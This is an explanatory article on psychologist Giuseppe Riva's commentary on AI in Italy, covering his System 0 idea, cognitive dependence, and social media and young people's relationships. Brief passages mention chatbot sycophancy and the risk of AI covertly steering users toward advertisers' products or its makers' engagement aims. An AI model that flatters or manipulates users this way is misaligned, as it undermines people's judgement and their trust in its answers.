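# Giuseppe Riva's public commentary on artificial intelligence in Italy

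## Who is Giuseppe Riva, and where does he speak to the Italian public about AI?

Giuseppe Riva is an Italian psychologist who studies how technology changes the way people think, feel and deal with one another. He is a full professor of psychology at the Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore, a private Catholic university based in Milan, where he directs the multidisciplinary Humane Technology Lab (HTLab). Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Italian newspapers and magazines have turned to him for a psychologist's view of artificial intelligence. He has written columns for two national dailies, *Corriere della Sera* and the business paper *Il Sole 24 Ore*, given interviews, and published a book for general readers on relationships in the age of social media and AI.

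### From virtual reality to AI

Riva came to AI from virtual reality. According to the science writer Pierangelo Garzia (2024), in *Non sono un'intelligenza artificiale* ("I am not an artificial intelligence"), Riva contributed to *Virtual*, Italy's first magazine on the subject, founded in 1993. He then studied augmented reality, social media and the use of new technologies in therapy and rehabilitation before turning to AI. Garzia credits him with almost a thousand scientific works. Well before chatbots, Riva also wrote books about young people and the media, including *Nativi digitali* ("Digital natives") and *Psicologia dei nuovi media* ("Psychology of the new media"), both listed by the bookseller Bookbot.

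Alongside his university chair, Riva has a post at the Istituto Auxologico Italiano, a research hospital in Milan. *Humane Artificial Intelligence*, a journal editorial by Riva, Wiederhold and Cipresso (2025), gives his affiliations as HTLab and the hospital's Applied Technology for Neuro-Psychology Lab. Garzia credits him with the idea for the hospital's "Cave", a room whose walls display a virtual scene around the patient. Staff use it for physical, psychological and cognitive rehabilitation. Garzia, who works for the hospital, writes that it was the first such room inside a hospital.

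Riva said in 2025 that such equipment appeals to psychologists because helping people to change always starts from experience, and experience is difficult to control. A virtual room gives the therapist some control over it. He therefore comes to the public debate on AI, even in his gloomy columns, as someone who has spent much of his career using digital technology with patients.

### The Humane Technology Lab

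The university set up HTLab in the 2020–21 academic year to promote research, especially interdisciplinary research, on how technologies interact with human experience. *Multidisciplinarità, la chiave per vincere la sfida di ChatGPT* ("Multidisciplinarity, the key to meeting the ChatGPT challenge"), a May 2025 newspaper page from Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore, gives this account and is also the source of Riva's remark about experience. His biography at the online magazine Impakter lists the areas the research covers as the psychological and social, educational, economic, legal and philosophical aspects of digital technology, especially AI and robotics.

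The lab worked with the university's Teaching and Learning Lab to run introductory AI courses that drew more than 1,100 students, and 160 lecturers enrolled in a parallel course for staff. It also co-funds two doctoral grants on AI as a "positive technology", the term in Riva's field for technology designed to improve the quality of people's experience. The university also credits Riva's work for a three-year joint research agreement with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

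The public events of the Humane Technology Lab (HTLab) show that it turned to AI recently. Its home page lists 25 events between June 2021 and May 2025, beginning with a webinar on whether there is such a thing as digital wisdom. In spring 2023 the lab was still focused on the metaverse, the idea of shared virtual worlds in which people would meet and work, and held one event each on work, education and communication there. A year later it ran a series on turning AI into a positive technology, with meetings on election campaigns, business decisions and the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. In May 2025 it held an event on AI and the labour market. The list doesn't record which events Riva spoke at, so it is evidence of the lab's interests and only indirectly of his views.

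### Large language models and the two systems of thought

When Riva writes about AI for the general public, he mostly means large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. Such a model is a very large network of adjustable numbers. During training, it predicts the next word or piece of a word in a text, and a computer compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later predictions. After a vast number of repetitions, the network has learned a lot about grammar, facts and styles of argument. Developers then train it further on sample answers and people's ratings so that it responds helpfully to questions. To write an answer, the model produces a likely next piece, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. This procedure is most reliable at producing fluent prose, but a fluent sentence may still be false.

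Riva describes language models differently to different readers. In a journal article written with Brenda Wiederhold and Fabrizia Mantovani, he compares a language model to a mind under hypnosis. Humane Technology Lab's *What hypnosis can teach us about Artificial Intelligence* explains that in both cases behaviour comes from automatic pattern completion without strong executive control, the supervision people normally exercise over their thoughts and actions. For newspaper readers, Riva (2023) wrote that tools like ChatGPT had learned to distil the human capital (skills and knowledge) in the billions of conversations on which they trained. "Conversations" is imprecise, since most of the training material is web pages, books and computer code.

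His best-known idea about AI builds on an older distinction in psychology, between System 1 and System 2. System 1 is fast, intuitive and automatic thinking, such as recognising anger in a face or finishing a familiar phrase. System 2 is slower, more analytical and reflective thinking, such as multiplying 17 by 24 or comparing two mortgages. The names describe two ways of thinking rather than two separate regions of the brain. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, made the distinction famous, and it had entered the Italian debate on AI before Riva added to it. In March 2024, ANSA's *Benanti, l'Ia terzo incomodo tra Sinner e Kasparov* (2024) reported that the theologian Paolo Benanti had drawn on Kahneman's two levels in a lecture in Rome on what happens when machines address people in language.

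On 22 October 2024, Riva and his co-authors proposed a third term, System 0, in an article in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The term refers to AI that processes information outside the mind before a person's own thinking begins. Much of the Italian press coverage of Riva goes back to that article.

### The texts he signed

Riva has two bylined newspaper columns, which are the firmest record of what he wanted to tell the public. The first appeared in *Corriere della Sera* on 18 December 2023 and is about what people can do together that language models cannot. The argument is his alone, but a sidebar says that AI might create 69 million jobs by 2027 and destroy 83 million. Neither number appears in Riva's text, so quoting them as his forecast would be a mistake.

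*Superpower*, the summary of the column by the university's Humane Technology Lab, also needs careful reading. It calls the piece an "article" at the top and an "interview" at the bottom, and says the piece stresses the importance of promoting more social interaction. Riva did not openly call for that. He ended by saying that on social networks the other person is there "ma non lo sento" ("but I don't feel them"), and did not state a remedy.

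The second column, *Linee guida per una Humane Ai nel diritto e nella società* ("Guidelines for a Humane AI in law and society"), appeared in *Il Sole 24 Ore* on 12 February 2026. In it, Boschetti and Riva (2026) put forward five principles for AI and the law. They credit the principles to Barbara Boschetti, Riva's colleague at the Università Cattolica, who developed them in a volume that Riva edited with Massimo Chiriatti. Riva endorsed the principles by co-signing the column, but the legal thinking is Boschetti's. The column also recommends the volume, which the university's press, Vita e Pensiero, offers as a free ebook.

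Riva's longest statement to general readers is *Io, noi, loro* (2025) ("I, we, they"), a 250-page paperback on relationships in the era of social media and AI, published by Il Mulino in January 2025. The publisher's description opens with the thesis that social media are not in themselves bad for the young. The university's announcement, Humane Technology Lab's *Me, Us, Them* (2025), opens with a quotation from Riva saying that digital hyper-connectedness threatens to erode people's sense of belonging together. The two points are compatible, but a journalist would write a different headline from each. The announcement also translates the book's central phrase inconsistently, as both "sense of We" and "sense of Us", which is a reason not to rely on the exact words of any quotation from Riva in the lab's English pages.

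Riva addresses the same concerns for a scholarly audience in *Digital "we"* (2025), an article in the journal *American Psychologist*. Impakter has also published three pieces by him in English for non-specialists, on AI and thinking, the inner workings of language models, and fake news.

### Interviews

Riva's most substantial interview on AI is in Garzia's article in the May 2024 issue of the monthly magazine *Mind*. The article surveys expert opinion and includes eight other scholars and writers. It directly quotes three answers from Riva, each several sentences long, so they are good evidence of his views at that date.

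Garzia, however, has close ties to Riva. According to the magazine's author note, he heads the press office at Auxologico, the hospital where Riva also works. He calls Riva a true source of pride for Italy and says he has known him closely for many years. He therefore has little reason to distort what Riva told him or to press him. He does find it not exactly reassuring, though, that Riva spoke of "mitigating" the risk that AI will reach unethical decisions, where one might have hoped for "eliminating".

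Garzia then writes that Riva is certainly not a dystopian but, if anything, a realist who leans towards the enthusiasts. Riva's three answers in the article give little support to this description. He expects AI to replace many existing occupations, worries that social media will polarise people further, and doubts that AI can grasp the ethical side of a decision. The benefit he allows is that social media will serve individual users better. Garzia bases his label on long acquaintance with Riva, and it fits Riva's work bringing virtual reality into a hospital better than it fits these answers.

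Riva also spoke to *la Repubblica* in January 2024 about social networks, in connection with the Pedretti case, in which a restaurant owner died after a dispute over an online review. Humane Technology Lab's *The interview with Prof. Riva on La Repubblica* (2024) summarises his explanation of why people can "triumph and fall in just 72 hours" online. The interview provides background on his views on relationships but does not discuss AI.

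His most recent contribution is in *Adolescenti e Ai* (2026), an article on teenagers and AI by Agnese Ranaldi, which the news channel Sky TG24 published on 17 October 2026. Ranaldi asks how it affects adolescents when a chatbot promises relief from the "cost of deciding alone". In the standfirst, she paraphrases Riva's warning that young people may delegate more than they should, so it is largely unclear how strongly he holds this view or on what conditions.

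### Press reports and publicity

Reports of his research are the least dependable guide. When the System 0 article appeared, the news site Il Sussidiario told its readers that System 0 "will be the new AI model" and would change human thinking so much that people risked losing the ability to decide. No such model exists, and the scientific article's title, *The Case for Human-AI Interaction as System 0 Thinking*, makes clear that the term concerns people's use of AI in general. Il Sussidiario also changed the tone. *AI's Next Frontier*, SciTechDaily's English-language report of the same work, warns against over-reliance on AI too, but also describes a possible leap forward in how people think and make decisions.

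Some of the confusion may arise because "System Zero" is used in more than one sense. *Intelligenza Artificiale in Psicologia* (Riva, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), published in an Italian journal for psychotherapists, uses the term for psychological support that combines AI with human intervention. This is narrower than its meaning in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

University publicity is accurate enough on dates, posts and courses, but it is weak evidence of an idea's merit. The page in *Il Sole 24 Ore* of 19 May 2025 is the clearest example. It has no byline, carries the university's name at the top, and quotes only university employees, including Riva. There is no confirmation that the university paid for it, but it is safest to read it as the university describing itself. The page calls System 0 an "epochal" step forward, which is praise from Riva's employer.

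Riva's talks and broadcasts are the least documented part of his commentary. The news list on the Humane Technology Lab's *AI Act* page records him as a guest on the television programme *Elisir* and on *ConverseRai*, where the topic was psychological technology for well-being, and as a speaker at Wired Health 2023 and LOG23. Because these entries are only headlines, they show that he was a familiar public speaker on technology by 2023, but not what he said about AI.

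## Does Riva think that relying on AI weakens people's own thinking?

Yes, if people accept what AI gives them without questioning it. In the university's press release on System 0, Riva and his colleague Mario Ubiali warned that people who passively accept AI's solutions might lose the ability "to think autonomously and develop innovative ideas". They were describing cognitive dependence, which means relying on AI for mental work so much that one's own judgement or skill weakens. They also expected AI to help people with problems too complex to handle alone. Neuroscience News carried the release in English as *How AI is Reshaping Human Thought and Decision-Making*.

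### How System 0 works

Riva traces his interest in the subject to looking for a place to have dinner in Los Angeles. He told Communications of the ACM, in *Can AI Expand the Human Mind?*, that he and a colleague both opened Google Maps and saw very different lists of restaurants. Each was choosing from "a simplified version of the world" that the software had fitted to their own past behaviour.

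Before a person starts thinking about a choice, software has already filtered and ranked the options, using a record of what that person has looked at, bought or asked for. The person then uses System 1, fast intuition, and System 2, slow reasoning, to choose among them. *AI Is Changing the Way We Think* (Riva and Chiriatti, 2024) describes a diner whose intuition responds to the photos on a review site while her reasoning compares reviews and prices, though AI has already tailored the recommendations to her. Her choice is then added to the record, which Riva and Chiriatti call a "cognitive shadow", and affects the next list she sees.

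Suppose a student has to write an essay on whether schools should ban phones, and asks ChatGPT for arguments before she has thought about it. It gives her four, in fluent prose. Using System 1, she immediately favors one, perhaps because it comes first. She then uses System 2 to look for counterexamples and improve the wording. But she is comparing only the arguments she was given, and never considers a fifth that she might have drawn from her own school. Her essay may well be better than the one she would have written alone, but she has skipped the effort of producing a first idea, and if she skips it every week she gets little practice at it. She would run much less of this risk if she wrote down her own view first and then asked ChatGPT to argue against it.

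The student at least knows she asked for help, but in many cases of System 0 the user doesn't ask. For example, a news feed sorts stories before anyone opens it, and Google sometimes shows an AI summary above its search results.

Riva and his co-authors call such AI an extension of the mind, an idea they take from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Clark and Chalmers argued in 1998 that an object outside the body can be part of someone's mind if it does a job that the brain would otherwise do. Their example is Otto, who keeps in a notebook what other people keep in memory. In *System 0*, Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2025) add criteria from the philosopher Richard Heersmink, who treats integration as a matter of degree that depends, among other things, on how reliable the tool is, how much the user trusts it and how closely it fits that person. A chatbot that someone has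 used daily for two years, and whose answers she accepts automatically, is therefore closer to being part of her mind than one she has tried once.

*Before You Think* (Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026), a paper that Riva co-wrote, argues that AI processes information without understanding it, so people have to supply the meaning. The zero in "System 0" marks this lack of understanding. Even as an extension of the mind, according to the paper, AI would not be a cognitive system in the way that Systems 1 and 2 are. Riva and Chiriatti also wrote in 2024 that AI recognises patterns but struggles with causes, a remark that is now dated because later models reason much better. The 2026 paper says that the question of whether AI understands can be left aside. The warning about relying on AI doesn't seem to depend on the answer, since a student can lean too heavily on a machine whether or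 not it understands her essay.

The threat to autonomy comes from lost practice and hidden influence. Riva and Chiriatti say that people who rely on AI for decisions may miss chances to sharpen their own skills. Riva also told Communications of the ACM that AI companies might take money from advertisers to steer users towards a product without telling them. He thought that a good AI agent could protect people from such influence by ignoring the results that companies push up the page.

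### What the article claims and what the press made of it

*The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking* (Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues, 2024), the article that made System 0 known, is a two-page argument, not an experiment. It proposes that data-driven AI systems together form "a distinct psychological system" that prepares material for Systems 1 and 2. The name is not Riva's own. Ganapini and colleagues trace it to a 2021 work by Massimo Chiriatti, the article's first author and a technology executive at the computer maker Lenovo. FBK Magazine, from an Italian research foundation, also credits him. In its press release, the university put its own professors, Riva and Ubiali, at the head of the team.

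Il Sussidiario mistook System 0 for an upcoming AI model and wrote that the study had shown AI to be changing human cognition already, which a two-page proposal cannot show. The site also paraphrased Riva, without quoting him, as expecting the loss of autonomy to be most visible in the younger generations, and it raised a concern about children who ask AI about every problem and stop interpreting the answers. Neither the paper's abstract nor the English press release mentions young people. Riva may well have made the remark, and it fits his later warning to Sky TG24 about teenagers who delegate too much, but it goes beyond the argument he and his colleagues summarised for scientists.

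It may make sense to single out the young, because children often don't know enough to disagree with an AI. According to Mango (2025), in *L'intelligenza artificiale e la "terza via" che supera il dualismo*, Chiriatti and Riva often use the example of a doctor who asks AI to find patterns in a vast number of cases or to suggest a diagnosis, and then judges the answer by intuition and experience. Mango, the general manager of an Italian technology events and research firm, presents the example as good news, but the doctor in it already knows enough to disagree with the AI.

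A second article in *Il Sussidiario*, relaying a long piece in *Corriere della Sera*, said the study had appeared in *Nature*, which is a separate journal from *Nature Human Behaviour* but has the same publisher. The article used the phrase "artificial unconsciousness" and repeated the *Corriere*'s comparison of the mind to something that technology has hacked.

Riva himself has used strong language. Università Cattolica's *Prof. Riva publishes in Nature*, which makes the same mistake about the journal, quotes him as saying that System 0 produces content "over which we have no control". The press release was milder. According to it, final control must stay in human hands and the outcome depends on how people guide the technology. The two statements are consistent if Riva meant that users do not control what reaches them but can still control what they do with it.

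### Objections and replies

Tyler Brooke-Wilson, a philosopher at Yale, told Communications of the ACM that he found the concept interesting but questioned the name. He would prefer something like "System Beta", to make clear that the process happens outside human cognition. He added that extended-mind theory has had little effect on how cognitive scientists work, since very few of them model people's notebooks as parts of their minds.

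His Yale colleague Julian Jara-Ettinger, who works on psychology and computer science, proposed a test: take the thing away and see what is left. He argued that people would have a fundamentally different kind of mind without System 2, and could not have invented rockets without writing. But he doubted that people who don't use ChatGPT are so different from those who do. He also said that people have feared for critical thinking at each step of progress, "and it hasn't quite happened". Elizabeth Churchill, a specialist in human-computer interaction, was more favourable. She compared System 0 to hunger or pain, which people feel before they reason and which influence the decision that follows.

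In *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure*, Riva (2025) responds to the objection that newspapers, libraries and broadcasters also filtered what people knew. He accepts that the individual features are old but argues that AI combines them in a new way, by filtering continuously, adjusting to each user and working across search, news, shopping and social life at once. This is a fair answer to whether AI differs from a newspaper, but it does not address Jara-Ettinger's doubt about whether people end up thinking worse.

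Riva proposes an experiment much like Jara-Ettinger's test. Participants would work for a time in a digital setting where AI ranks, filters and summarises information in the background. The researchers would then remove or degrade the AI and record how far performance falls and how participants change their approach. A large drop would suggest that the AI had become part of how they think, and a small one that they had only been using a tool. The paper contains no such experiment and no data. Riva illustrates dependence through an invented character, Sarah, who realises during a presentation that she has not finished a complex thought unaided for a long time. *Position* (2026), which is otherwise sympathetic to System 0, calls it a theoretical proposal that still lacks direct empirical validation.

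### How the idea has changed

The papers since 2024 have made the warning more specific. In 2025 Chiriatti and colleagues added that AI may narrow thinking through sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, and by amplifying biases. In a preprint on learning from the same year, Riva described a "comfort-growth paradox", in which people like AI that is agreeable and easy to use but develop by struggling with things that are neither. He proposed that AI give beginners plenty of help and withdraw it as they improve. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of generative AI and human skills, cites a version of the idea published in *Cognitive Systems Research* and a related paper by Riva and Pedreschi, both from 2026.

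The 2026 paper by Ganapini and colleagues goes much further and introduces the term "cognitive colonization". By this the authors mean that AI brings its makers' aims into a person's thinking, where she takes them for her own. They set four conditions:

- The person relies on the AI habitually and takes its results as her own judgements.
- Someone else has set the goals that the AI pursues, such as keeping users engaged.
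- She would reject the resulting influence if she reflected on it.
- She cannot see that influence at the moment of use.

A calculator fails the test because it computes what its user asks for and has no commercial interest in the answer.

Riva and his co-authors present colonization as a theoretical construct that researchers have not yet isolated. The idea is also hard to reconcile with Riva's 2025 paper, which gave System 0's "location outside the individual mind" as its real novelty. A year later, he and his co-authors argued that AI threatens people because it has become part of the mind. They add that it is integrated without being native, like a naturalised citizen, who is fully a citizen but became one by another route. The comparison helps, but Brooke-Wilson's doubt about where System 0 is located still has some force.

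### What experiments show

The closest experimental test comes from Shaw and Nave (2026), who support a rival theory. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, they call AI "System 3", a form of artificial cognition outside the brain that can supplement or replace a person's reasoning. They ran three experiments in which people could consult an AI assistant while solving problems. According to Ganapini and colleagues' summary, most of those who consulted the AI adopted its answers even when the answers were systematically wrong, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". Neither time pressure nor incentives removed the effect, and people who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt its wrong answers.

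Riva and his co-authors accept the findings but dispute the interpretation. They say that people defer to a confident doctor or colleague in the same way, and they expect that a human adviser giving the same wrong answers would have had much the same effect, though they don't report testing this. They also object that System 3 covers only occasions when someone chooses to consult a chatbot, while much of AI's influence comes earlier. Wharton Executive Education (2026) notes that deferring may be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate than people. The experiments show how easily people follow a faulty AI, but not that those people became worse at reasoning by themselves.

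A 2023 experiment by Vicente and Matute comes closer to showing a lasting effect. Ganapini and colleagues report that participants who did a simulated medical diagnosis task with help from a biased AI system kept making its characteristic error when they continued without it. In 2025 Glickman and Sharot found that people absorb and then amplify an AI's biases, more strongly than when people influence one another, and that participants often did not realise how much the AI had affected them. Both results support Riva's claim about hidden influence. But picking up a particular error is different from losing the ability to think, and people could presumably pick up good habits from an accurate system in the same way.

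The 2026 paper's best evidence for loss of skill is about navigation. Dahmani and Bohbot reported in 2020 that habitual users of satellite navigation were worse at finding their way without it. The finding fits Riva's warning well, though a chatbot, unlike a navigation app, can explain, question and correct.

A study of chess students by Bastani, Poulidis and Bastani bears more directly on learning. Clawlab Research's *The Augmentation Condition*, an unsigned web page, describes it. More than 200 students trained for three months. One group could ask AI for help whenever they liked, while the system limited and delayed help for the other. The first group improved by 30% and the second by 64%. These figures are second-hand and the source is weak, so they deserve some caution. If they are right, they support Riva's proposal to ration help more than any general case against AI, because both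 groups improved, although the students with unlimited help learned less than they might have.

Riva's conditional warning therefore has some support, because people accept bad answers from AI and can keep repeating its errors after they stop using it. The broader fear that regular use will leave people less able to think remains unproven, as does the claim that the young are most at risk. To test the claim about age, researchers would have to give the same AI to people of different ages, then take it away and compare what each group could do without it.

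### Teaching people to use ChatGPT

Riva's remedy is to change the software and teach its users. According to Università Cattolica's *AI and Human Cognitive Processes* (2025), he wants interfaces that show how uncertain an answer is and adapt to what the user knows. Explanations alone may not be enough, since people often accept an AI's suggestion intuitively even when they can see the reasons for it.

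*Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (2026) supports Riva on teaching. It reports a discussion of System 0 as a possible new cognitive system. The participants thought that handing tasks to AI could free people for harder thinking, provided they had the skills to decide when to trust it.

Courses at Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore are meant to teach such skills. The university describes two for students. The first was voluntary and open to new undergraduates in Milan. It ran twice, with eight hours of Saturday-morning classes each time, and covered AI basics, writing instructions for a chatbot, and ethics. The second, "Menti curiose" ("Curious minds"), was also open to students in Brescia, Piacenza and Cremona, and added law and the main AI tools. A separate course for lecturers covered using AI in teaching and helping students develop critical and analytical skills.

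Riva said the student courses were meant to show how ChatGPT is influencing people's lives and to give students skills they could use in their studies and at work. He did not present them mainly as a defence against dependence on AI. His lab is also helping to test ALeC, a virtual assistant that answers students' questions using materials their lecturer has chosen and checked.

More than 1,100 students and 160 lecturers enrolled, which shows that people wanted the training. The university also reports high satisfaction, but does not report whether participants afterwards questioned AI's answers more often or did more of their own thinking first. Riva's most recent theory makes this missing information more important. In the 2026 paper, he and his co-authors argue that better critical thinking is still necessary but will not be enough if AI's aims have already become part of how a person thinks.

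## What does he say AI and social media do to young people and their relationships?

Riva says that social media give young people more ties than any earlier generation had, but weaken their ability to feel and act as part of a group. He says AI can repeat what people have learned together but can't produce such knowledge itself. He also argues that it offers company that many people may come to prefer to each other's.

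### What ChatGPT cannot make

Riva's December 2023 column in *Corriere della Sera* starts from human capital, the economic value of a person's knowledge, skills and experience. He calls it a social "superpower" and argues that people produce it only by interacting with one another. In his view, a person without social contact could have intelligence and creativity, but not human capital. He says ChatGPT can give the human capital it has distilled to anyone who asks well, but can't generate any, because people together produce more than the sum of their parts and AIs don't.

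People manage this through the We-mode (modalità-Noi), a way of thinking in which they act as members of a group. According to Riva, the shared experience of a physical place activates it through three processes. Members build a common autobiographical memory around the place. They become attuned to one another, which makes empathy easier. They also pay attention to the same things, which synchronizes their brain waves. The group can then do things no member could do alone. Riva's examples are Italy's victory in the Davis Cup team tennis competition and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.

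He compares such groups with computers that have several processors, which can also split up a complex task and work on the pieces at the same time, but he says that technology cannot reproduce collective intentions. The philosopher John Searle's term means aims that members of a group hold jointly and feel bound by. *Searching for the Metaverse* (Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani, 2024), the scholarly article closest to the column, explains the difference between private and collective aims through another philosopher, Raimo Tuomela. Two people who share a taxi to the same destination are each pursuing a private aim, while members of a community act for a purpose that they recognise as the group's.

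At the end of the column, Riva calls social networks "non luoghi" ("non-places") from a cognitive point of view and argues that moving relationships onto them has weakened the We-mode. He says people have more ties than ever, but these don't generate social capital, the value that lies in ties and trust between people.

By then he has moved from human capital to social capital. As early as the third sentence, he uses "social capital" for what a person's knowledge, skills and experience produce, which is a description of human capital. The two are connected, and in their article Riva and his co-authors cite a 1988 paper by the sociologist James Coleman called "Social capital in the creation of human capital". But someone can also build human capital alone, by practising the piano or working through a manual, and a group of close friends may trust each other a great deal but have few skills.

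The slip does little harm to what Riva says about social networks, which is about trust and belonging throughout, but it does more harm to what he says about AI. If he means that AI cannot produce new knowledge, he is now wrong. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, from the AI company Anthropic, mentions AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis that produced new mathematics. He may well be right if he means that AIs cannot form ties of trust, but then the amount of human knowledge ChatGPT has distilled is irrelevant.

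### The sense of "we"

In *Io, noi, loro*, Riva argues that social media harm young people mainly by reducing their ability to create and keep a "senso del Noi" ("sense of We"). According to the publisher's description, AI and the techniques platforms use to keep users engaged are also eroding people's ability to take part in offline communities. On this view, a teenager with 600 followers may still lack a group that expects her to come and notices when she doesn't.

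Riva devotes a chapter of the book to how adolescents form an identity by exploring possibilities and committing to some of them. He also includes a section on the dark side of being a "we", so he doesn't treat group feeling as good in itself. He discusses ChatGPT and the metaverse together as simulations of being a "we".

According to the Humane Technology Lab, he recommends teaching people to use technology critically, creating meeting places that join the digital and physical worlds, and encouraging respect and responsibility online. Only the second deals directly with the loss he describes, because a girl who uses Instagram critically may still be using it alone in her room.

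Riva made a similar point on the Rai television programme *ConverseRai*. HTLab's summary of his appearance, *Psychotechnologies for well-being*, reports that young people have more relationships than ever but are much lonelier than in the past. It gives no figures for either claim.

In "Digital 'we'", an article for psychologists, Riva adds a second danger. As people rely on generative AI to communicate and create, what they produce may become more alike, and culture may change less. In the newspaper column, he said only that AI failed to add anything, but here he suggests it could make people less inventive. He also says that algorithms reinforce homophily, the tendency to mix with people like oneself, and he connects both dangers with the comfort-growth paradox. He is more careful here than in the column, writing that AI "risks" reducing novelty and that comfortable design "may" suppress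 creativity. The abstract describes a danger to human sociality in general, not to young people in particular, so it doesn't support the idea that the young suffer most.

In another 2025 paper, Riva extends the worry to politics. He draws on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that people reason mainly to persuade others and to check what others tell them. Such reasoning works best when everyone starts from the same basic facts. Algorithms that give each user a different selection of facts would therefore make it harder for people to reason together, even if each person reasoned as well as before.

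### How strong is the neuroscience?

*Searching for the Metaverse* cites evidence from several lines of research. "Place cells" in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, fire when a person or animal is in a particular spot, and people seem to organise their memories of events around places. Mirror neurons fire both when a person performs an action and when they watch someone else perform it. The hormone oxytocin makes people pay more attention to those who matter to them. Hyperscanning records the activity of several brains at once. When Dikker and colleagues used it with a school class on 11 days, they found that students whose brain activity was more closely aligned were also more engaged and felt closer to one another.

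These studies show what happens when people do things together, but none followed people as their friendships moved online to see whether the We-mode grew weaker. Some of the evidence about places comes from rats. Riva and colleagues also report that people who simply hear the same story show matching heart rates and brain activity, so two people's brains may align because they are following the same thing, whether or not they feel like a group.

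Their own article also casts doubt on the need for a physical place. They argue that virtual reality can trigger most of the We-mode's processes, citing place cells that fire in rats exploring virtual environments, a review of 43 studies on empathy, and experiments in which people's brains synchronised in a virtual setting. If so, a convincing feeling of being together may be enough. The review *The neurosociological paradigm of the metaverse* says that brains can synchronise even when people are not physically present and cannot directly see or hear each other.

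Some evidence supports Riva. *Social cognitive neuroscience in the digital age*, another review, describes research in which babies' brains responded more strongly when they saw a person move an object than when the object moved by itself. The difference disappeared on video. It is plausible that screens weaken some of the brain's responses to people, but the review notes that very few studies have directly compared those responses in person and at a distance.

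Riva's claim about social capital is weaker in the scholarly article than in the newspaper. In the *Corriere* he said that online ties do not generate social capital. Three weeks later he and his co-authors wrote that online communities maximise "bridging" social capital, which connects people of different backgrounds and gives them access to new information and opportunities. In their view, people online mostly lose "bonding" social capital, the strong cohesion of a close group. They also say that online communities always consist of people with the same interests. This seems to conflict with the claim about bridging, though members of a chess forum could share an interest and differ in age, income and nationality.

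Other researchers see online contact more favourably. The sociologist Barry Wellman and many after him have argued that digital networks reach further than physical ones and let people maintain more ties. Technology can also strengthen a community that already shares a physical place. Riva and his co-authors describe a project at the Camfield Estates housing development that gave every family a computer and provided local online content and a technology centre. The residents' sense of community improved.

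Riva is more cautious in his claims about mental health than many who warn about social media. *The Disembodied Disconnect Hypothesis* (Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani, 2024) acknowledges that many studies have found only correlations, which could arise because lonely teenagers spend more time online. It also cites research that found small or inconsistent causal effects. Its hypothesis is that digital platforms change how people relate to one another without fundamentally altering how the mind works.

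In November 2024, Riva wrote for the news service 360info that people with good social skills use social media to widen their networks, while those who are already lonely brood, compare themselves unfavourably with others and see their offline ties weaken. This would explain why the average effect is small, since the first group's gains would offset the second group's losses. But the average would also be small if social media had little effect on anyone. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure people's social skills first and then check whether the effects on the two groups go in opposite directions.

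Riva has also softened the central claim for general readers. He wrote in the *Corriere* that social networks had weakened the We-mode, but only that they "may be weakening it" in *How 'we-mode' built civilization, and why it's at risk* (2025), an opinion piece in *The Jakarta Post*.

### Chatbots as company

In May 2024 Riva told Garzia that once AI and the metaverse were combined, many people might prefer "controllable and predictable" virtual agents to other people. Teenagers began confiding in ordinary chatbots on their phones, without the metaverse.

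L'Indipendente's *Giovani e chatbot* ("Young people and chatbots"), an article from January 2026, reports what Save the Children found among Italians aged 15 to 19:

| What they reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Using chatbots | 68.3% |
| Relying on companion apps such as Character AI | 9.3% |
| Using general chatbots for company | 4.2% |
| Consulting AI when sad, lonely or anxious | 41.8% |
| Asking AI for advice before an important personal decision | 42.8% |

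Few Italian teenagers, then, look to a chatbot for company, but many have turned to one at a difficult moment. The figures don't show that teenagers prefer chatbots to people. The 41.8% includes anyone who has asked ChatGPT for comfort, whether once or every night. One teenager told Save the Children that chatbots were better than finding nobody to talk to. Antonella Inverno, the charity's head of research, mentions children without siblings, parents who both work long hours, and afternoons alone at home. Riva's explanation, that people may like an agent they can control, leaves out those who have little human company to choose instead.

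*When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026), a study of Social.AI, an app on which all the other users are AIs, gives mixed support to his prediction. It reports that some people who had suffered rejection found encouragement there. Others used the app to rehearse before sharing their ideas with real people, which is closer to a way of returning to human company than a replacement for it. Critics objected that the app gave a false sense of companionship, and some complained that its agents' comments weren't human enough. Predictability seems to put off some people as well as attract others.

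In their 2025 article for psychotherapists, Riva and colleagues say that AI can make psychological support continuously available, lower its cost, reach people who live far from a therapist, track symptoms as they change, and spare people some of the stigma of asking for help. They also warn of threats to privacy, biased algorithms and the risk that patients will rely on AI too much. They add that AI is not a person and has no empathy, humour or irony. They therefore recommend combining it with human help, which they call "System Zero".

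The name is unfortunate because Riva uses almost the same one, System 0, for something he warns about. The recommendation is sensible and close to the view of Alberto Parabiaghi, a psychotherapist and researcher at the Mario Negri Institute. He told L'Indipendente that generative AI could be useful for teaching people about mental health, but that a general chatbot left to talk freely with a troubled teenager might be worse than nothing. The teenagers in the Save the Children survey who turned to AI when they were sad may have had the AI in Riva's combination but not the human.

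### Do AIs add anything by working together?

In 2023, Riva said that interacting AIs add nothing beyond the sum of their parts, which is mainly a claim about performance. He later said that machines lack collective intentions, which is a claim about whether they can share an aim. AIs could work well together without sharing an aim in Searle's sense, so the two claims need separate tests.

Teams of AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little human direction, can now do very large jobs. In 2026 dozens of copies of Anthropic's AI, Claude, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in 1995. According to Anthropic, the proof took 11 days and is 13 million lines long, and people gave only occasional high-level mathematical instructions. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped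 collaborating effectively. They succeeded after the researchers gave them a shared platform with a map of which theorems depended on which, so each agent could see what to prove next.

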